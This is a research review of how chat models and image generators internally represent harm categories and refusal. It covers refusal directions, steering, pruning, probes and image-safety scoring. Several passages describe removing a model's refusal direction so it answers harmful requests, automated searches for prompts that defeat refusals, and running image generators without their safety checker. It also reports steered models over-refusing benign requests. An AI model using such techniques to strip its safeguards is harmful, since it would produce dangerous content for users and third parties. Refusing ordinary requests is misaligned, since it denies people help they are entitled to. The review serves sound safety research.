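# How harm concepts are organized in text, image and multimodal models

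## Harm categories, safety training and how sharing is measured

A harm category is a kind of harmful content, such as violence, hate or sexual material, named in a benchmark or policy. Companies that build chat models and image generators use lists of these categories to decide what their systems should not produce. Researchers use the same lists to study whether a model handles the categories through shared or separate internal mechanisms, which affects whether a fix for one harm will also work for others.

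Experiments on text and image models have so far produced different results. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that deleting the weights behind one category of harmful answer in a chat model also reduced harmful answers in the other categories. But when Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, steered an image generator away from hate, the share of harmful images it produced for sexual prompts rose slightly, from 67.2% without steering to 72.4%. The experiments have little in common beyond the category names. One team removed weights and graded written answers, while the other steered the model as it ran and counted harmful images. Chat models can also refuse requests, which ordinary image generators cannot do.

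### How a chat model answers

A chat model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In the standard design, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out, each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it:

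new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

The attention step in each layer brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, processes each token's list of numbers separately. A token's list at a given layer is called its activation. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

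A model pretrained on a large body of text will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Alignment training then teaches it to help with acceptable requests and decline harmful ones. A refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is a string of tokens like any other, and the model can write it in reply to any request. Refusing a request is also different from recognizing that it is harmful, since a model may be able to explain what is wrong with a request whether or not it declines it.

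Chat software puts marker tokens before and after the user's message. Arditi and colleagues focus on the activations at the markers between the request and the reply, when the model has processed the whole request but has not started generating the reply.

### How an image generator draws

Many image-safety experiments use Stable Diffusion, an openly released diffusion model. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) describes its three parts: a text encoder that turns the prompt into vectors, a denoising network called a U-Net, and a decoder. Generation starts from random noise in a compressed version of image space. At each step the U-Net predicts the noise in the current state, and the program subtracts some of it. After about 50 steps the decoder turns the result into a picture.

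The prompt gets its grip through classifier-free guidance. During training, developers withhold the text at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. During generation the network makes both predictions at every step, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

guided prediction = ε(z) + s × (ε(z, c) − ε(z))

Here z is the current noisy state, c the encoded prompt, ε the network's noise prediction and s the guidance scale. If one component of the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Some safety methods also compute such a difference for an unwanted concept and move the prediction in the opposite direction.

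This loop has no step that corresponds to a refusal, and it produces an image whatever the prompt. The first release of Stable Diffusion included a safety checker, but this was a separate classifier that inspected finished images and withheld some of them. Gandikota and colleagues point out that users who have the code can run the generator without it. Weakening refusal in a chat model therefore disrupts a behaviour that alignment training instilled for many harm categories at once, and a standard image generator has no comparable behaviour.

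### Directions, steering and pruning in two dimensions

Real activations hold thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the tools work. Suppose a model's average activation is (1, 1) for harmless requests, (4, 1) for violent ones and (4, 5) for hateful ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the other two gives a violence direction of (3, 0) and a hate direction of (3, 4). Researchers often compute directions in real models the same way.

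Cosine similarity multiplies the two directions entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the two lengths: (3 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (3 × 5) = 0.6. The combinations of the two directions form a subspace. In this example the subspace is the whole plane, so any third category's direction would fall inside it. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, the subspace would be a very small part of the whole, so checking whether a third category's direction falls inside it would be informative.

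Steering adds a direction to an activation. Adding (3, 0) to a harmless request at (1, 1) moves it to (4, 1), where the violent requests are. An experimenter can also remove a direction by deleting the part of each activation that lies along it. Removing the violence direction sets the first number to zero everywhere, so harmless requests average (0, 1) and hateful ones (0, 5). The gap between them shrinks from 5 to 4, so four fifths of the hate signal remains even though the violence and hate directions have a cosine of 0.6.

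It is hard to say what counts as a high cosine. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so even 0.3 is far above chance. But the choice of harmless examples can inflate the cosine. If the harmless average moves to (−9, 1), perhaps because blander requests were chosen, the directions become (13, 0) and (13, 4), and their cosine is 0.96 even though neither harmful average has moved.

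Pruning works on weights, the fixed numbers by which a model multiplies its activations. In a simplified example, a model's push toward violent text is 2 times the first activation, and its push toward hateful text is that same quantity plus 1 times the second activation. A hateful request with activations of 4 and 5 then produces a push of 13 toward hateful text. Setting the shared weight of 2 to zero eliminates the push toward violent text and reduces the push toward hateful text from 13 to 5. Setting the other weight to zero changes only the push toward hateful text. Pruning for one category can therefore strongly affect a second, while pruning for the second hardly affects the first, depending on which weights the experimenter picked.

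### Three meanings of "shared structure"

When researchers write that harm categories share structure, they may mean that the category directions point the same way, that an intervention fitted on one category also changes another (category transfer), or that the same weights are necessary for both. Any of these findings can occur without the others.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of transfer between directions that differ. The researchers computed a separate refusal direction for each of eleven sets of requests, some harmful and others merely incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In the chat model Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them raised refusals by about the same amount, on both harmful and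 harmless requests. When the researchers instead removed the safety-derived direction, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the non-safety requests they were meant to decline. Even within one study, the amount of transfer depended on whether the researchers added a direction or removed it.

Conversely, if later layers don't use the first number in the example above, two categories could have identical directions along it and steering would change nothing.

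Some weights are necessary for hate and violence only because they are necessary for writing sentences, and pruning them would stop the model from writing at all. Orgad and colleagues guard against this by sparing the weights that matter most for harmless tasks. They also compare the overlap between the weight sets for two harms with the overlap between those for a harm and trivia questions, because the first figure means little without the second. They claim only that the identified weights are necessary, not that they are sufficient, since the model collapses when they keep those weights and zero all the rest.

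### The seven categories of I2P

A common list of harm categories for images comes from the Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) benchmark, which Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. The seven categories are hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. The team searched Lexica, a public gallery of Stable Diffusion images, for 26 keywords and phrases and took the prompts behind the top 250 results for each. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts.

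The categories are loose search terms. "Humiliation" and "suffering" count as violence, "mocking" as harassment, and "eating disorder" as self-harm. The hate category comes from a single search for the word "hate". The gallery matched images to keywords by overall similarity, so a prompt may contain nothing objectionable. A text-toxicity tool marked only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. *PromptGuard* (2025), a later moderation method, reclassified the prompts it used because of wrong or unsuitable labels. A prompt can also belong to several categories, and one in both violence and shocking will produce apparent transfer between the two.

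Still, separate rates for the seven categories can show differences that a single overall rate would hide. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained on data that its developers had filtered for sexual content. Compared with version 1.4, its rate of inappropriate images fell from 35% to 29% on sexual prompts but rose from 40% to 44% on hate and from 34% to 40% on harassment. The new version also had a different text encoder, so these changes can't be attributed to the filter alone.

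### Scoring text

The simplest score for a chat model is its refusal rate. Arditi and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Phrase matching cannot show whether the other answers are coherent or harmful, so they also have a second model label each answer safe or unsafe. Joad and colleagues use a trained classifier to detect refusals and report the rate on both harmful and harmless requests. Without the rate on harmless requests, a model that refused everything would seem to show strong transfer between harm categories.

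StrongREJECT, a graded score that Orgad and colleagues use, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on both the model's willingness to comply and how specific and relevant its answer is. A model that replies to every request with gibberish has a refusal rate of zero but also a harmfulness score near zero. Experiments that measure refusal and experiments that measure harmful content can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same model.

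### Scoring images

Image researchers mainly use two automatic tools, NudeNet and Q16. NudeNet detects exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. Q16 covers other inappropriate content. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built it on CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space, and tuned it on 2,941 photographs that people had rated from immoral to moral. They deliberately made it conservative so that it would catch everything a human should look at. The rated photographs included almost no nudity, so researchers pair Q16 with NudeNet and usually call an image inappropriate if either tool flags it.

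The details of that rule vary between papers. *Safe Latent Diffusion* counts only exposed genitalia as a NudeNet hit, while *SHIFT* (2026) counts nine kinds of exposure, including feet, armpits and bellies. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses a confidence threshold of 0.45 for one image generator and 0.6 for another, to match earlier papers. Rates in the same table can be compared, but rates from different papers often measure different things.

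Q16 also gives each image a single label that doesn't specify the category of harm. A 43% rate for violence means that at least one of the two tools flagged 43% of the images from violence prompts, for any reason. A nude image generated from a violence prompt counts toward that rate, so erasing nudity can lower the violence figure without reducing violence in the images. False alarms also keep the measured rates above zero. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that false alarms occur at about the rate that remained under their strongest safety setting, which was 9% overall.

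*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested Q16 and NudeNet on about 10,000 images that the researchers had labelled by hand. Together, the two tools had an F1 score of 0.665. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe images caught, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

Newer work replaces the detectors with a vision-language model. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) shows NudeNet flagging swimwear and passing images that have collapsed into noise. The paper instead uses a vision-language model to label each image as a full violation, partial, safe or not relevant, and counts partial and safe as success. With partial and safe merged, the model's labels matched those of the majority of human raters on 82.6% of images. The model is strict, however, and people agreed with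 32 of the 85 full violations it reported.

| Category | Schramowski and colleagues: Stable Diffusion 1.4 images flagged | Qu and colleagues: F1 of Q16 (NudeNet for sexual) | Kil and colleagues: judge agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40% | 0.533 | 78.6% |
| Harassment | 34% | 0.475 | 70.0% |
| Violence | 43% | 0.648 | 90.0% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 0.483 | 82.1% |
| Sexual | 35% | 0.624 | 93.0% |
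| Shocking | 52% | 0.784 | 76.2% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 0.571 | 88.4% |

The choice of scorer can reverse which method looks better. On self-harm prompts, Q16 flagged 13% of the images made under the strongest Safe Latent Diffusion setting and 55% of those made with Kil and colleagues' method. Their judge gave success rates of 5% for the first and 58% for the second. The most likely explanation is that the strong setting ruined most of its images or moved them off the subject, which Q16 cannot detect, though the same team made both the judge and the method it scored higher. Hate and harassment are near the bottom of both accuracy columns, so a finding that an intervention did not reduce hate in images rests on less accurate measurement than the same finding about sexual content.

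## The refusal direction in chat models

A chat model tends to decline requests about weapons, slurs and fraud in much the same words, so a single internal signal might cause all of these refusals. Arditi and colleagues reported such a signal in 2024. Later researchers have kept part of their account and revised the rest. Their revisions affect what we can learn about harm categories from refusals.

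### One direction in thirteen models

The team studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They took 128 harmful requests from four public test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. For each model they recorded the activations at the marker tokens after the request and subtracted one average from the other:

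r(l, i) = mean of x(l, i) over harmful requests − mean of x(l, i) over harmless requests

Here x(l, i) is the activation at layer l and marker position i, and r is a difference-in-means vector. Each pair of layer and position gives its own vector. The team used separate validation requests to pick the one with the strongest effect on refusal and the least effect on other behaviour.

Arditi and colleagues then tested the chosen direction on new requests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. With the direction removed, the models refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. When the team added the direction, the models also refused harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. The team concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

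That conclusion doesn't rule out that refusal also depends on other directions. We can also learn little from it about harm categories, because the harmful average mixes many kinds of request. The calculation returns one vector whether or not the categories share a direction. In the two-dimensional example above, the violence direction was (3, 0) and the hate direction was (3, 4). Their average is (3, 2), which has a cosine of 0.83 with the first and 0.94 with the second.

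### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that removing it change the replies to harmful requests but not to harmless ones. Many directions met both conditions, and the team found that they fill whole regions of activation space, which have the shape of a cone:

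r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

The vectors b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular to one another. If b₁ points right and b₂ points up, the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. The subspace spanned by the same two vectors is the whole plane, including the lower left quarter, where directions reduce refusal.

The team tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tried. As a cone's dimension grew, its weakest directions lost much of their effect, and this happened faster in small models. This may be because larger models have more room for such cones. Activations in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model have 5,120 entries, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

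Two refusal directions can be perpendicular without being separate mechanisms. Deleting one at a given layer leaves the activation's component along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers compute with the altered activation. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector, the component along that vector also fell in later layers. Removing the difference-in-means vector likewise reduced the component along the other direction in later layers.

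They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. Their search, which penalized any such change, still found several directions that affected refusal. Removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, which suggests that they are different parts of the mechanism. The evidence is not conclusive, because the team optimized every direction toward the same target replies and each additional direction had a weaker effect than the last.

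The team fitted these cones on mixed harmful requests, so there is no reason to read one axis as violence and another as hate. But the result about perpendicular directions still applies to harm categories, so even a cosine of zero between the directions for two categories would not show that a model handles them separately.

### Recognizing harm and declining

A well-aligned model refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, so a vector that separates the two groups could represent either harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by examining a model's mistakes, in which it accepts harmful requests or refuses harmless ones.

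Activations for harmful requests that the model wrongly accepted lay closer to those for other harmful requests at the last token of the user's request, but closer to those for accepted harmless requests at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers. Wrongly refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern. The first position thus reflects mainly whether a request is harmful, and the second mainly whether the model is about to refuse it. Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

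Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone can't tell the two apart. The team instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request to make a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model answers "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changes this to "No", which labels the request harmless. The refusal direction seems to favour words of denial whatever the question.

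A reader of Zhao and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The team agreed that the effect may be shallow, and said that without the forced choice the model sometimes declines and sometimes still answers with something like "No".

The same post reports that refusal directions are fairly similar across kinds of risk, while harmfulness directions can differ. The team suggests this could explain why training a model to accept unsafe requests in one area sometimes makes it less strict in others, since such training may act mostly on the shared refusal signal. They leave testing this to future work.

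*HARC* (2026) shows that the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions also varies across layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions diverge most in the late layers. The paper proposes a way to couple them during alignment.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, found much closer agreement between the harm and refusal directions, at 0.76 to 0.97 of ceiling. The ceiling is the agreement between separate noisy estimates of the same direction, so a value of 1 would mean that the harm and refusal directions were as similar as two estimates of one direction. They call the match approximate. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, who used two different tokens, they read both directions at the same token, just before the reply begins. They also computed the refusal direction by comparing refused with accepted requests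 among harmful ones only. If models refuse the worst requests most reliably, differences in severity will make the two directions more similar.

Even so, a model could represent a request as harmful without refusing it. The team gave eight models the same harmful tasks in conversation and as jobs to carry out with software tools. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of them in conversation and 10% with tools, and the other seven models also refused less often with tools. Harm directions fitted on the conversations still separated harmful from harmless tool requests, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. At the same harm score, the models were less likely to refuse when they had tools.

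### Eleven types of refusal

Joad and colleagues computed eleven refusal directions, which typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. To check that these differences were more than sampling noise, they recomputed the directions from fresh samples of 32 requests a model should decline and 32 benign ones. Directions for the same type agreed closely, with average cosines between 0.956 and 0.990.

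However, the eleven types are a mixture. The table sorts them and gives the main form of reply when the researchers steered Gemma-2-9B along each direction, using 25 harmful requests per direction. A language model classified the replies.

| Type of request | What the type describes | Main form of reply in Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | A harm category | Safety or ethics (72%) |
| Help with crimes | A harm category | Safety or ethics (88%) |
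| Inappropriate topics | A broad content policy | Safety or ethics (100%) |
| WildGuard harmful requests | Mixed harms | Safety or ethics (100%) |
| CoCoNot safety concerns | Mixed harms | Safety or ethics (56%) |
| XSTest requests | A test set for over-refusal | Safety or ethics (60%) |
| Unqualified advice | A professional boundary | Safety or ethics (100%) |
| Humanizing | Treats the model as a person | Lack of ability (100%) |
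| Unsupported | Beyond the model's abilities | Lack of ability (100%) |
| Indeterminate | Has no determinate answer | Lack of ability (92%) |
| Incomplete | Lacks needed information | Unclear request (76%) |

Only the first two rows are harm categories like those in I2P. The last five are reasons for declining that have little to do with the type of harm. When the researchers grouped the directions by cosine similarity, the main split separated the safety and policy types from the humanizing, unsupported, indeterminate and incomplete types. The low similarities across that split don't show whether violence and sexual content have different directions.

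The choice of direction clearly affected the wording of replies. When Gemma was asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it did not understand under the incomplete-request direction, and that an AI assistant is not capable of stealing under the humanizing direction. The effect was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where safety language was the most common response even to the humanizing direction (48% and 64% of replies, respectively).

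The choice of direction had much less effect on the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal (refusing benign requests). With the hate-speech direction at a strength of 30, Gemma refused 98% of the requests it should decline and 65% of the benign ones. The indeterminate-request direction had to be twice as strong to produce similar rates, 98% and 71%. These middle strengths are the informative ones because at the highest strength Gemma refused almost everything along every direction, which would have hidden any differences between them.

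The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find out why such different directions act alike. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. Gemma's dictionaries had 16,384 latents at each of the three layers studied. For each refusal type, the researchers ranked the latents by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on benign requests that the model answered, and kept the top 1,000.

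At the three layers, 878, 893 and 882 latents appeared on all eleven lists, whereas unrelated lists of that length would have almost none in common. The remaining latents, a little over a tenth of each list, appeared on only some lists and matched particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers or short replies expressing incomprehension. Two types can therefore share nearly all their latents and still have different directions, because the latents have different weights in each.

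The shared core may be smaller than these counts suggest. Ten of the eleven types used the same pool of benign requests, so part of the overlap could reflect what those requests lack. A list of 1,000 latents is also very long for this purpose. Steering performance peaked at about ten latents per type, and adding lower-ranked ones introduced noise. The shared latents also don't have fixed meanings. GPT-4 labelled them from examples, and it linked latent 550 to public-harm communications in the combined data but to unsupported kinds of media in a set about the model's abilities.

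### Refusing for lack of knowledge and for safety

The types in that study differ in topic and phrasing as well as in the reason for refusing. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for this with 213 sets of four matched requests. In a typical set, one request asks for the phone number of a person who does not exist, which the model cannot know, and another asks for a real person's private number. The other two are close variants that the model can properly answer. Subtracting each variant from its counterpart gives a knowledge-refusal direction and a safety-refusal direction.

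At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. That is higher than most of the cosines between Joad and colleagues' types. The matched wording and the choice of the best layer are likely reasons. A classifier trained on activations for the safety pairs sorted the knowledge pairs with 80% to 86% accuracy. One trained on the knowledge pairs sorted the safety pairs with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The cosine cannot show this asymmetry because it is the same whichever direction comes first.

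Son and colleagues describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that a shared signal first commits the model to refusing and the last layers then add the reason. At the final layer, the shared direction raises the probability of words like "sorry" and "regret", and the difference between the two directions separates words about availability from words about law and privacy. The order of these steps is less certain than the name implies, because the gap in classifier accuracy was already present in early layers.

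### Many detectors and one act

A simple model accounts for much of this evidence. Suppose that one detector responds to violence, another to hate and a third to missing information, and that the chat model refuses whenever the sum of their outputs exceeds 5. Adding 6 to the sum causes a refusal, just as an output of 6 from any one detector would. Damaging the step that turns the sum into a refusal affects refusals of all three types, while damaging the hate detector affects only refusals of hate. These results are possible even if the detectors are entirely separate. The simple model does not explain why refusals are worded differently, which would require some information about the reason for refusing to reach the output as well.

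Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tried to distinguish this arrangement from one with separate refusal circuits. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?". The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.252 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.28 in the 2-billion-parameter version. When they added the harmful-request direction on questions about the model, the model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its vocabulary changed. The frequency of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size produced at most 2.16.

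The authors favour two separate circuits because interventions on the two directions worked at different depths. At layer 31, however, the intervention aimed at harmful requests also weakened refusals of questions about the model, as one would expect if both types of refusal shared a late-layer mechanism for writing the refusal. The data can hardly settle the question, since the directions were fitted on 10 prompts per category and most tests used only 10 to 20. The cosine between the two directions is also uncertain. It is based on a classifier's decision boundary, and when the authors recomputed the harmful-request direction from the same prompts by difference in means, the two versions had a cosine of only 0.68 with each other.

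If many harm detectors trigger the same refusal mechanism, an intervention on refusal will transfer between harm categories even when the model represents those categories separately. Studying how the model represents the categories therefore requires evidence other than refusal rates, such as probes that detect individual harms in the activations, or pruning experiments that separate the ability to write harmful text from the refusal to write it.

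## Probes for fifty-five kinds of harm

A linear probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations, so it can detect a harmful request whether or not the model refuses. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. The weights form a direction in activation space, so researchers can compare the probes for different harms by cosine similarity.

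Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 subtypes of harm in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing*. The subtypes, which include racial hate, employment scams and weapons, come from CatQA, a set of questions in 11 categories with five subtypes each. For each subtype, the researchers trained the probes on 10 harmful questions and 10 harmless prompts from Alpaca. The main probes used the output of the attention step, with a separate probe for each layer. Their accuracy averaged about 0.9 and varied little between subtypes.

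### An effective rank of one

At each layer the team stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and split it into perpendicular components, ordered by how much of the vectors' total squared length, or energy, each one holds. They defined effective rank as the fewest components that together hold 95% of the energy:

effective rank = smallest k for which (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

Here σᵢ² is the energy in component i. The effective rank was 1 at nearly every layer. The result was weaker in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, where the rank dropped to 1 as the team lowered the energy threshold. Other papers define effective rank differently, so these figures are not directly comparable with the ranks reported for image generators' text encoders.

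A rank of 1 is a strong result, because one component can hold 95% of the energy only if the cosines between probes are near 0.95. Suppose each of the 55 probes is the sum of two parts of equal length, one shared by all the probes and one unique to that probe and perpendicular to all the other parts. Any two probes then have a cosine of 0.5. The first component holds (1 + 54 × 0.5) / 55, or about 51%, of the energy, and reaching 95% takes 50 components. The cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues found between refusal directions would give an effective rank close to the number of directions.

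The 55 probes were nearly parallel. The authors interpret their common direction as harmfulness, but it could partly reflect the harmless prompts used for comparison, which came from a single source for all the probes.

### What the harmless prompts contribute

The problem is easiest to see with differences between averages. If h is the average activation for one subtype, m the average over all 55 and b the average for the harmless prompts, the subtype's direction is

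h − b = (m − b) + (h − m)

The term m − b is the same for every subtype. It contains whatever distinguishes the harmful questions as a group from Alpaca, which may be harm but may also be length, phrasing or subject matter. A trained probe is not exactly a difference of averages, but training also favors any feature that separates the two sets.

Suppose the 55 subtype averages each lie one unit from a central point, in mutually perpendicular directions, and the harmless average lies some distance from that point in a direction perpendicular to all of those. Moving the harmless average farther away raises the cosines, as in the two-dimensional example above, and also lowers the effective rank.

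| Distance of harmless average | Cosine between subtypes | Energy in first component | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 51% | 50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 80% | 42 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 90% | 28 |
| 4.4 | 0.95 | 95% | 1 |

The relations between the harmful subtypes are identical in all four rows, so an effective rank of 1 can't distinguish "harmful" from "unlike the harmless dataset". The first row could occur without a real difference between the two sets. If every group were 10 prompts from the same pool, and all 55 comparisons reused the same harmless 10, sampling error in the harmless average alone would produce cosines of about 0.5.

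Some of the subtypes also make "harmfulness" a poor name for the common direction. CatQA includes retirement planning, tax planning and lobbying, which a company might restrict by policy but which have little in common with racial hate. A useful control would train the same probes on 55 harmless topics, with questions worded like the harmful ones. If those probes were also nearly parallel, the common direction would have little to do with harm.

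Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a related test in *False Sense of Security*, using the same Llama model and also Alpaca as the harmless set. They trained probes to detect malicious prompts, then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of those prompts but keep the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, labelled about 79% of the harmless rewrites as malicious. When the team also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly labelled 96% as harmless. A simple classifier that only counted words and short word sequences did almost as well as the probes on the original data.

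The probes also did badly on malicious prompts from other datasets. One that scored 99.5% on prompts like its training data caught 41.7% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench. This drop may exaggerate the problem, because a probe can still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones when its cut-off is wrong for a new dataset. The rewrites are stronger evidence because they show what the probe had learned to detect.

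Wang and colleagues argue that the model itself understands harm, because Llama classified 99.8% of AdvBench and all of Alpaca correctly when they asked it directly. But they used the ordinary datasets, where the differences in wording that helped the probes could also have helped the model.

### What was left after removing the main direction

In Shah and colleagues' follow-up tests, the probes' accuracy on new data was only about 0.65. The team also removed the dominant direction, which held nearly all the energy in the probe weights, from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87, so that direction was hardly needed to tell the two sets apart. Energy measures how similar the probes are, not how much of the available information they use.

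The remaining information doesn't look much like knowledge of particular harms. The tokens that most strongly activated the new probe for racial and ethnic hate at layer 28 included "thriller", "film" and "hardware". Those for the employment scams probe at layer 24 included "Paul" and "Space". The original probes made similar mistakes. One gave a score of 0.92 to the word "weapon" in a sentence about a chef sharpening kitchen knives.

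The team also grouped the original 55 probes by similarity and compared the groups with CatQA's 11 categories. Agreement, measured by the adjusted Rand index (1 is perfect, about 0 is chance), averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072. Probes for two kinds of fraud were apparently no more alike than probes for fraud and self-harm. With only 10 harmful examples per probe, what is specific to each probe may be mostly noise, so this is weak evidence that the model lacks finer distinctions.

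Steering Llama along the dominant direction reportedly nearly eliminated harmful answers with little loss of general ability. But with probes fitted to the full activations instead of the attention output, the effect varied widely with steering strength, and the share of safe answers peaked at about 92%, compared with 89% without steering. In Llama, steering greatly reduced the success rate of an automated search for prompts that defeat refusals, but in Qwen the rate stayed at 100%.

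They also tried removing directions from the activations. The figures below show the percentage of answers to JailbreakBench requests that were safe. The Llama row uses the probes fitted to full activations.

| Model | No intervention | Dominant direction removed | Whole subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 89 | 92 | 94 |
| Qwen | 92 | 92 | 94 |

On 100 requests, these gains amount to a few answers at most. It is also odd to see gains rather than losses. If the model used this subspace to recognize harmful requests, removing it should have weakened refusals, as removing the refusal direction did for Arditi and colleagues.

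### Matching harmful and harmless prompts

A better comparison uses harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, built 100 matched pairs for each of CatQA's 11 categories. One pair asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow either illegal cannabis or heirloom tomatoes. A further 100 pairs mixed the categories and gave a general harm direction. The researchers then removed the general part from each category's direction:

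category residual = v − (v · g)g

Here v is the category's direction, and g is the general direction scaled to length 1. If categories differed only in topic, adding a residual to a harmless request should not make it seem harmful. To test this, the team added each residual to harmless requests in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and asked whether the request could cause harm.

The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence (a single category in CatQA) had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and those for the other five categories, including malware and fraud, had little or none. The ranking of categories was very similar across models (rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97). Some categories therefore seem to carry their own harm signal in addition to the shared one.

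A larger effect on harm judgments again did not mean a larger effect on refusals. In Qwen, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1% of cases. The illegal-activity residual raised that share by 5.1 points and caused refusals in 7.1% of cases.

The size of these signals is less clear. Park and colleagues scaled all the residuals to the same length before adding them, so a residual that makes up a tiny part of a category's direction could still have a large effect. They also kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. This selection may have mixed some refusal into the directions.

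The residuals also interact with the general harm direction. Most of them increased the activations' similarity to that direction in later layers, more than random perpendicular directions did. Wollschläger and colleagues found similar interactions between perpendicular refusal directions.

### Seven categories during training

Another check is to test a model at different stages of training, because a network with random weights cannot have learned anything about harm. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, an exploratory post by Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi on the forum LessWrong, compares 39 checkpoints (saved versions) of Olmo 3 7B, from the start of training to the finished chat model. LessWrong's automatic filter rejected an earlier version of the post under the site's rule against text written or edited with a language model. This account follows the revised version from June 2026.

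The team used seven harm categories from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful prompts, with 1,000 training prompts per category. They computed each direction as a difference of averages at layer 15, with Alpaca again as the only harmless set.

At the first checkpoint, before any training, the directions already separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of around 0.9, evidently because the two sets used different words. When the team had a language model rewrite the test prompts with new vocabulary, early scores in some categories fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum, so the rewriting must have left other clues in place.

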